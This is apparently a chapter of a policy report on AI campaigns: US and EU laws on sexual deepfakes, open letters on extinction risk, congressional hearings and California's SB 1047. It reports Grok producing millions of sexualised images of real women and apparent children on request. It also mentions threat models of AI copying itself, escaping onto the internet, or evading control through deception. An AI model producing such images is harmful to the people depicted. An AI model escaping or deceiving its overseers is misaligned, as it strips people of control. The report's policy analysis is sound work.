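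In 2022, Congress let people sue in federal court over real intimate images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that members then introduced several bills to extend this right to images made or altered with AI.

### Two schoolgirls and a pop star

In October 2023 boys at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, used AI to make nude images of girls in their year. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, began lobbying state and federal politicians with her mother. The same month, in Aledo, Texas, a classmate of Elliston Berry, also 14, used AI to make nude images of her and several of her friends and spread them on Snapchat.

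Berry's family spent months asking Snapchat to delete the pictures. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Klobuchar-Cruz Take it Down Act signed by Trump*, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, said that the company refused for nearly a year and that a visit to his office by Berry and her mother then inspired the Take It Down Act. "Nearly a year" is a little loose, because the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* dates the bill's unveiling to 18 June 2024, eight months after the incident. A senator also has good reason to credit a constituent. But the text of the bill supports his account, because the main thing it added to older proposals was a duty on platforms to remove such pictures, which is what Berry's family had asked Snapchat to do.

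The best-known case came in January 2024, between the schoolgirls' ordeal and Cruz's bill, when sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew tens of millions of views before the company removed it, and X then briefly blocked searches for Swift's name. Within a week, a group of senators led by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible.

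House members had introduced a bill on sexual deepfakes in 2023, before the Swift images made the subject front-page news. Swift never testified, but the teenagers and a few other advocates returned to Congress repeatedly. *Klobuchar's Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Signed into Law*, published by Sen. Amy Klobuchar's office, contains a statement in which Cruz names four of them, including Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator whose son killed himself after an extortionist threatened to publish intimate pictures.

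### How the Take It Down Act passed

Klobuchar was Cruz's partner on the bill. The bill is a useful comparison with the election bill that failed, because she promoted both in the same Congress, each with a Republican cosponsor.

The Senate first passed the Take It Down Act in December 2024 by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a bill through if no senator objects. House leaders added the bill to a large spending package, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked the package for reasons unrelated to the bill. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February without objection.

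First Lady Melania Trump then took up the bill. On 3 March she joined a discussion with victims at the Capitol, organised by Cruz and Representative Maria Salazar, and called what teenage girls go through "heartbreaking". The next day President Trump told Congress that he looked forward to signing the bill. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. Newser's *Both Trumps Sign Take It Down Act* names the two opponents as Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison. The president signed the bill on 19 May, eleven months after Cruz had unveiled it.

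The First Lady's support gave the bill higher priority in the House. The House had failed to finish the bill in 2024, and Republican leaders were unlikely to let her only legislative cause fail a second time. Her support probably did not win many votes, because the bill had already passed the Senate twice without opposition.

Technology companies helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass by not opposing it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* reports more than 120 supporting organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, X, Amazon and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. These companies had often fought proposals to make them responsible for what users post, but the Act required little of them. A platform has to act only after somebody complains. It cannot be sued for removing a lawful image in good faith, and victims cannot sue it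 for failing to remove a reported image, because only a federal agency enforces the duty. Most large platforms already banned sexual images posted without consent and had forms for reporting them.

The Act has two parts. The first, which took effect immediately, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of a real person without consent. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

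The second part gave platforms a year to set up a clear way for people to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and copies of it. The Federal Trade Commission also advises them to give each request a number so that victims can track it (*Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

### Wrongful takedowns

Critics of the Act objected to its removal duty, and almost nobody defended sexual deepfakes. A platform risks a large penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but none for deleting a lawful one. A small website with 48 hours to decide therefore has a strong incentive to delete whatever anyone reports. The Act lacks two protections found in the copyright system, on which its procedure is loosely based: a way for users to contest a removal, and penalties for people who knowingly make false claims.

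*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) adds that the removal system may cover more material than the criminal offence, and calls the technology industry's support shortsighted. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, similarly criticises the bill's broad scope and few safeguards. Other critics feared that people might report legal pornography and gay and transgender material because they disapproved of it. Trump increased the suspicion in his speech to Congress by promising to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

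The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for a federal criminal law for more than a decade, was the Act's most awkward critic. It welcomed the criminal provisions but would not endorse the removal duty, which it considered open to abuse and likely to disappoint victims.

Supporters replied that the Constitution permits the law. *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, argues that the Supreme Court already lets Congress restrict child sexual abuse material, obscenity and speech that is integral to a crime, and that intimate images published without consent belong in the same category. Supporters could also point out that a valid takedown request needs a signature, contact details and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that the subject did not consent.

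That is a good defence of the criminal offence but a weaker one of the removal duty. Critics worry that platforms will delete lawful images by mistake or out of caution, and the fact that Congress may ban other images doesn't answer that worry. Requiring a signature also won't deter someone who is willing to lie and faces no penalty. But a procedure that takes weeks does little for a victim whose picture is spreading through a school, and Congress had to decide who should bear the harm from mistakes. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish what they remove, so nobody can yet say how often they remove images wrongly.

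### Enforcement so far

On the scale used for the four campaigns, the Take It Down Act has reached the fifth outcome, mostly through its criminal provisions. In April 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under it. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* says Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 AI models on one phone. He harassed former partners with threats and fabricated sexual images, and made images of local boys.

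In September, a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Those are older and graver crimes, and they probably account for most of the sentence. But Ohio had no specific law on deepfakes, so the federal Act filled a gap there.

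In June 2026 federal agents seized two web addresses, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, where people had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first such seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) quotes experts who say that cases involving such images are becoming harder to prosecute.

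The FTC has been gentler. In May, its chairman wrote to 15 major companies to remind them of the deadline. Later that month, the FTC (2026) warned a dozen websites offering "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photo into a nude, that they seemed to be breaking the law and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September it was still asking the public to report platforms that ignored requests, and by early December it does not appear to have sued or fined anyone. Six months is a short time for a federal agency, but there is little public evidence yet of how well the removal duty works, and that was the part of the law that Berry's case had inspired.

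### Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered that they could reply to any woman's photo and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. Grok then published the result under the original post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

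Earlier scandals had involved an obscure app or an anonymous user, but this time anyone could see who was responsible. A large company's own product made the images and published them publicly, and the company's owner was one of the most famous people in the world. X had endorsed the Take It Down Act a few months before. The company first limited image editing to paying subscribers, which critics said put a price on abuse, and then said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people.

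The scandal exposed a weakness in the American law, which does not require companies to build models that refuse to make such images. The Act's removal duty was not yet in force, and it would have dealt with the pictures one by one, after the damage was done. Its criminal offence applies to people who knowingly publish an image, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a company whose chatbot published one at a user's request.

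Britain acted quickly because Parliament had already passed a law in 2025 against creating sexual deepfakes, after a campaign led by the Conservative peer Charlotte Owen. Sharing them was already an offence, but ministers had not yet brought the new law into force. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok, the government promised to do so, and the offence of creating them took effect the following month. The government also announced that it would ban nudification tools and require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, the same limit as in American law. Ofcom, the regulator for online safety, opened an investigation into X. This is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window, because the scandal added urgency to a proposal that campaigners had finished months before.

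### The European ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

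The ban also covers general-purpose products. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the European market without adequate safeguards against such material, for example in how it handles prompts or detects abuse. In effect, the company has to prevent the image, while the American law only requires somebody to remove it. The ban's effect will depend largely on which safeguards regulators accept as adequate, since no filter stops every request and people can run freely available models on their own computers.

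The dates suggest that the Grok scandal made a difference. The European Commission had proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its other duties, in November 2025, a few weeks before the scandal. That proposal did not include a ban on nudification. The Parliament pressed for one in 2026, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish member Michael McNamara, who was steering the package through. The ban became law within a year, helped by the fact that a suitable bill was already moving. The campaign against facial recognition, by contrast, had changed little in the Commission's draft on live face scanning.

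### A popular bill without a vote

Washington's first response to Grok came just as fast, when the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, as it had in July 2024. The bill would let a person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, or asked for it and received it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue.

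The DEFIANCE Act seems to have every advantage the Take It Down Act had. The victims are identifiable, the request is narrow, and the bill extends the right to sue that Congress created in 2022. It also avoids the main objection to the earlier Act, because it targets the people who make and spread images and has no removal procedure to abuse. The digital rights group Fight for the Future praises it as a model for AI legislation in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, and OpenAI also supports it. The clearest criticism on record came in June 2024 from Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, who said that platforms acting in good faith could face a flood of lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill a month later.

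Yet the House has not voted. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who has herself been the target of sexual deepfakes, leads the House bill with the Republican Laurel Lee. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) reports that four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success before a possible run for president in 2028. The sources are anonymous and want the bill to pass, so their account of the motive needs some caution. But Lee has publicly voiced concern about the delay, and Jim Jordan, whose committee is responsible for the bill, called it very important but gave no date.

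Paris Hilton's support did not break the deadlock. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that she went back on 17 November, ten months after her first visit, and said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her existed online. The House had still not voted by 2 December, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends. A leader who controls the timetable can stop a bill without anyone arguing against it. Semblen, which records what members have said in their own words, found eight in favour, none against and 525 with no stated position.

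### Why sexual images produced stronger laws

The courts account for much of the difference. California's AB 2655, which covered political candidates, and the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, imposed nearly the same duty on platforms to remove reported deepfakes. X sued to stop the first and endorsed the second. Section 230 explains part of the difference, because it blocks states from imposing such a duty, while Congress can make exceptions to its own law. The subject also mattered. A fake video of a candidate is often satire or argument, so a judge has to consider whether the government is silencing its critics, which is not a concern with a fake nude of a 14-year-old. The Take It Down Act's removal duty is still new, and a court might yet find fault with it.

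Judges also consider whether there is a real victim. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-generated child sexual abuse material if it depicts no actual child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing the material.

Identifiable victims clearly helped in Congress too, but they can't be the whole explanation, because women had been describing this abuse since 2017. In 2023, cheap apps brought the harm to ordinary schools, so any member of Congress could imagine it happening to a constituent's daughter, and the victims were now children whom nobody could accuse of courting attention. The teenagers then found sponsors in both parties. The success of a campaign with victims seems to depend a good deal on who they are and which politicians they can reach.

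An election deepfake has a victim as well, but the victim is a politician with a press office, and many voters are glad to see a rival party's candidate mocked. The larger harm is to the electorate, and it is nearly impossible to show that a particular video changed a result. Campaigners had to ask for a broad rule to prevent a harm spread across many voters. The one quick success, the ruling on automated calls, extended an existing law, which was also possible for sexual images.

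Laws on sexual images also faced weaker opposition than rules on elections. No company or party wanted to defend tools that make fake nude images of schoolgirls, and the platforms could accept a removal duty that resembled their existing policies. Rules on political advertising apply to legislators' own campaigns, so passing a federal limit would require members of Congress to vote to restrict their own advertising.

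## Open letters on extinction risk and the first hearings, 2023–2025

Until 2023, few politicians had heard of the people who feared that AI might escape human control, though the concern was not new. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to more readers in 2014. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023, quotes Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to these circles, recalling many conversations five or more years earlier about how to get officials to take the danger seriously.

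OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The first open letter followed later that month.

### A pause letter and a single sentence

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
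| Ask | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, plus a list of new rules | To treat extinction risk as a global priority, with no specific policy |
| Early signatories | More than 1,000, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | More than 350, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
| Leading AI companies | Few signatures | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta |
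| Signature checks | Some false names got onto the list before publication | The organiser confirmed each signature by email or in person |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on companies to use a six-month pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If companies would not pause, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

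No major company paused. O'Brien (2025) notes in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the computation used in training.

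The sharpest reply came from researchers the letter cited. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru had also co-written the *Gender Shades* study of facial analysis software. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that the letter fed hype about imaginary machine minds and ignored the harm companies were already causing.

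The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. Hendrycks said that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". The statement gives its purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, since many had admitted it only in private.

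The heads of three rival companies could sign the one-sentence statement because it made no policy request and so committed them to nothing. It was also easy to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October. Campaigners later used it in private briefings for lawmakers.

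The statement proposed no policy for legislators to vote on. It also didn't explain how extinction would happen, and Roose observed that researchers sometimes didn't explain this either. AI companies were willing to propose policies. A week before the statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues had proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Critics suspected that large companies wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

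### Altman's testimony

Altman had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the statement appeared, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, 2023). Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea and compared it to licensing nuclear power plants. Montgomery disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. At least four senators backed a new federal agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

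Extinction, the subject of the statement published later that May, barely came up at the hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

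When Senator John Kennedy demanded two or three reforms in plain English, Altman gave a more specific answer, proposing, among other things, tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Most of the other questions concerned problems the senators already knew, such as elections, local news and their failure to regulate social media. Judging by this exchange, a committee is unlikely to work out the danger from an alignment specialist's general warning.

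The hearing reached only the first of the five outcomes. Fortune saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules, and Congress never created the agency. The pause letter had come out seven weeks earlier, but Senator Josh Hawley attributed the hearing to the technology's new prominence, saying that a year before it "had not burst into public consciousness". Altman would probably have appeared before the Senate because of ChatGPT even if no letter had been published. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

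### An executive order, a summit and a European law

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. In a statement to the Senate that November, Bourgon (2023) pointed out that the order was unclear about whether companies had to run any tests, and that a company that must report only the tests it chooses to run has a reason to run fewer.

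The order imposed binding duties, which puts it near the fourth outcome, but no legislature had voted for it. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The order had several possible sources. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, told colleagues before the order's release that RAND's analyses had informed it. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, said that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. There is less direct evidence that the letters influenced the order.

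Two days after Biden signed the order, Sunak opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration was not binding, so the summit counts as a meeting, the first outcome. The summit did leave institutions behind, as Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models and Bengio took charge of an international scientific report.

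Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the May statement, and later quoted the statement when explaining the government's policy. This is the best evidence that either letter influenced a government. However, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, so their private lobbying might have been enough on its own.

The European Union's AI Act went furthest, reaching the fourth outcome, binding law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for violations in August 2026.

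The push for these duties began before the letters. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021, and national governments had added such systems to their draft of the Act in December 2022. But in April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied publicly to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules for very powerful AI. The Act's preamble also repeats the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control" almost word for word, which suggests that the summit helped put alignment into European law. The preamble guides interpretation of the Act but imposes no duties.

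### An advocate and a sceptic

Between September and December 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. One of the two held on 6 December was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, and Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, both submitted written statements.

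Bourgon's first premise was that developers would probably soon build AI that surpassed people at most intellectual tasks. Bourgon admitted that nobody could give a date, but argued that progress would not stop at the human level because it had not stopped there in chess. Omaar (2023) did not deny this, but argued that because experts disagreed and politicians could not tell which of them were right, the government should prepare without assuming that such AI was close. Progress since then has made Bourgon's first premise the easiest to defend.

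The second premise was that people would lose control of such systems. According to Bourgon, engineers grow modern AI more than they build it, and they cannot interpret the trillions of numbers inside it. He argued that a system could harm people without hating them, just as humans have wiped out other species while pursuing their own goals. If developers built smarter-than-human AI before they learned to align it, he said, the most likely result would be extinction.

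Omaar accepted that accidents, misuse or a destabilised nuclear balance could in theory cause a catastrophe. But the scenarios were mostly informal, and a survey had found that it was no longer clear which ones experts considered most plausible. Omaar compared the fear to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

The comparison with the collider is weak because physicists could point out to its critics that cosmic rays hit the Earth with even greater energy and do no harm, and there is no similar reassurance about AI. Bourgon's case has a gap at the last step. If nobody understands these systems, then nobody can be sure of controlling them, but that alone doesn't show that extinction is the most likely result. For that claim, the statement relied largely on MIRI's own assessment.

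Bourgon and Omaar disagreed most about the remedy. Bourgon wanted an office with power to license frontier AI, a register of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Omaar proposed a research institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define human-level AI, devise tests for it, and plan what to do if someone built it, and companies would take part voluntarily. Omaar's institute might raise the alarm too late, because it would do so only once the system existed, while Bourgon's coalition might give up great benefits to prevent something that would never have happened. Both wanted better tests, which Congress could have funded without settling the argument.

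Omaar also objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that April, arguing that religious language polarises people and makes good-faith discussion harder. Sunak had put Hogarth in charge of the UK government's AI taskforce, so the phrase had evidently not hurt Hogarth's standing in London. Bourgon avoided the phrase but did mention one identifiable victim, a wife whose graphic design business was losing out to image generators. Her case illustrated present economic harm rather than loss of control.

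The four senators published a "roadmap" in May 2024. They recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and asked committees to consider when developers should have to test models before release. They attached no bill, so the forums also produced only the first outcome.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that discussion of extinction risk had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Legislators made the same complaint as *Nature*. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*,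 though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had signed the May statement, told Politico that hardly any of the groups lobbying on extinction asked for rules on biased facial recognition.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the objection into steps: talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, this attracts investment, and the excitement then crowds out work on present harms. The fear may not have caused the investment, since ChatGPT could have produced both. Investment also doesn't necessarily crowd out concern about present harms, because companies worry about scandals that damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms.

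Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

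The extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. But in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people.

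A study participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend that morning on facial recognition. The participants also read the headlines only once, while lobbyists repeat their message for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open whether extinction talk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

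Congress's record gives little support to the objection that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. The other Insight Forums covered subjects such as work, elections, privacy and copyright. Congress has since passed a law on sexual deepfakes, but by the end of 2025 it had passed none requiring developers to guard against loss of control. It might have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it had already failed to regulate facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, before the letters were published.

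### Funded staff in Washington

Critics also asked who was putting extinction on the agenda. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and places them for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which had also been an early backer of OpenAI. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy funded staff who worked for all three senators helping Schumer with AI. The foundation gave more than $15 million in 2023 to RAND, which played a large part in the executive order.

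One biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". Others suspected that the funders wanted licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it was improper for fellows to work on policies their funder had an interest in.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that focusing on catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research. He said that evidence about catastrophes is scarce because they have not happened yet, and that people had called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative until Covid-19. This is a fair defence of the cause, but it does not answer Stretton's objection, which would apply even if the danger were real. The money clearly bought access, but it is harder to show that it bought results in Congress, because the senators with funded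 staff produced the roadmap but no law on extinction risk.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

With its *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried to combine the brevity of the May 2023 statement with a demand. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it.

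Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the organisers also recruited people from well outside the technology industry, including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, conservative commentators with influence among Trump's supporters, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan signed too. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

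*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes further than the reported answers, because people who dislike unregulated development may still want their country to build superintelligence first.

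Tegmark told O'Brien that the aim was to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. Campaigners had tried to stigmatise autonomous weapons in the same way, and both campaigns have had trouble defining what to prohibit. A regulator would have to decide in advance which training run might produce superintelligence, and the statement includes no test for that. The signatories also didn't entirely agree on what they were asking for. Stuart Russell, who had also campaigned against autonomous weapons, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. No government has adopted the prohibition, and AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 asked for tools to pace development rather than a ban.

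## State laws on frontier AI and the attempt to block them, 2024–2026

By early 2024 Congress had held hearings and forums on advanced AI, but no bill was close to passing. Advocates turned to the states, as campaigners against facial recognition had turned to cities. California mattered most because most leading developers had their headquarters there, and its legislature could regulate them without waiting for Congress.

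Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three: Encode Justice, a youth organisation; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power; and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center had published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI nine months earlier.

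### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Biden's executive order had set the same threshold for operations. The largest models of the time had used about a tenth as many, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis of the bill. SB 1047 would therefore not have applied to any existing model at first.

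Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, or mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power also had to check who their customers were.

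The definition also covered alignment risk, though without naming it. Critical harms included death or damage on the same scale caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The committee's analysis was more direct and twice quoted AI company employees on "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Wiener usually avoided this argument in public. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, describes a bill against cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause these harms and that "it's not science fiction at all". Legislators then only had to believe that criminals would misuse a powerful tool, which is much easier than believing that the tool might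 have its own goals.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. Some early changes made it stricter. In June the committee abolished an exemption that let developers certify their own models as harmless, and made outside audits compulsory. The exemption had also been unworkable, since developers had to claim it before they had trained the model. In August the changes mostly favoured the industry. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists them for one of the sponsors:

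- A planned new state agency disappeared, and an existing one took over its main tasks.
- Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model had no duties at all.

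According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 30 to 9 the next day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate's majority was big enough, but the Assembly's was six votes short.

### Who supported it and who opposed it

Opponents of SB 1047 included Meta, OpenAI and the main trade associations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, three prominent California Democrats in Congress, also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, arguing that it could stifle innovation and pointing to Congress's own work on AI.

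Developers who publish their models for anyone to download feared that the law would hold them liable for what strangers did with a copy, or make them build in a remote off switch. The amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies a developer controlled, which addressed the second fear but only part of the first. In September, three weeks after Wiener had replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees".

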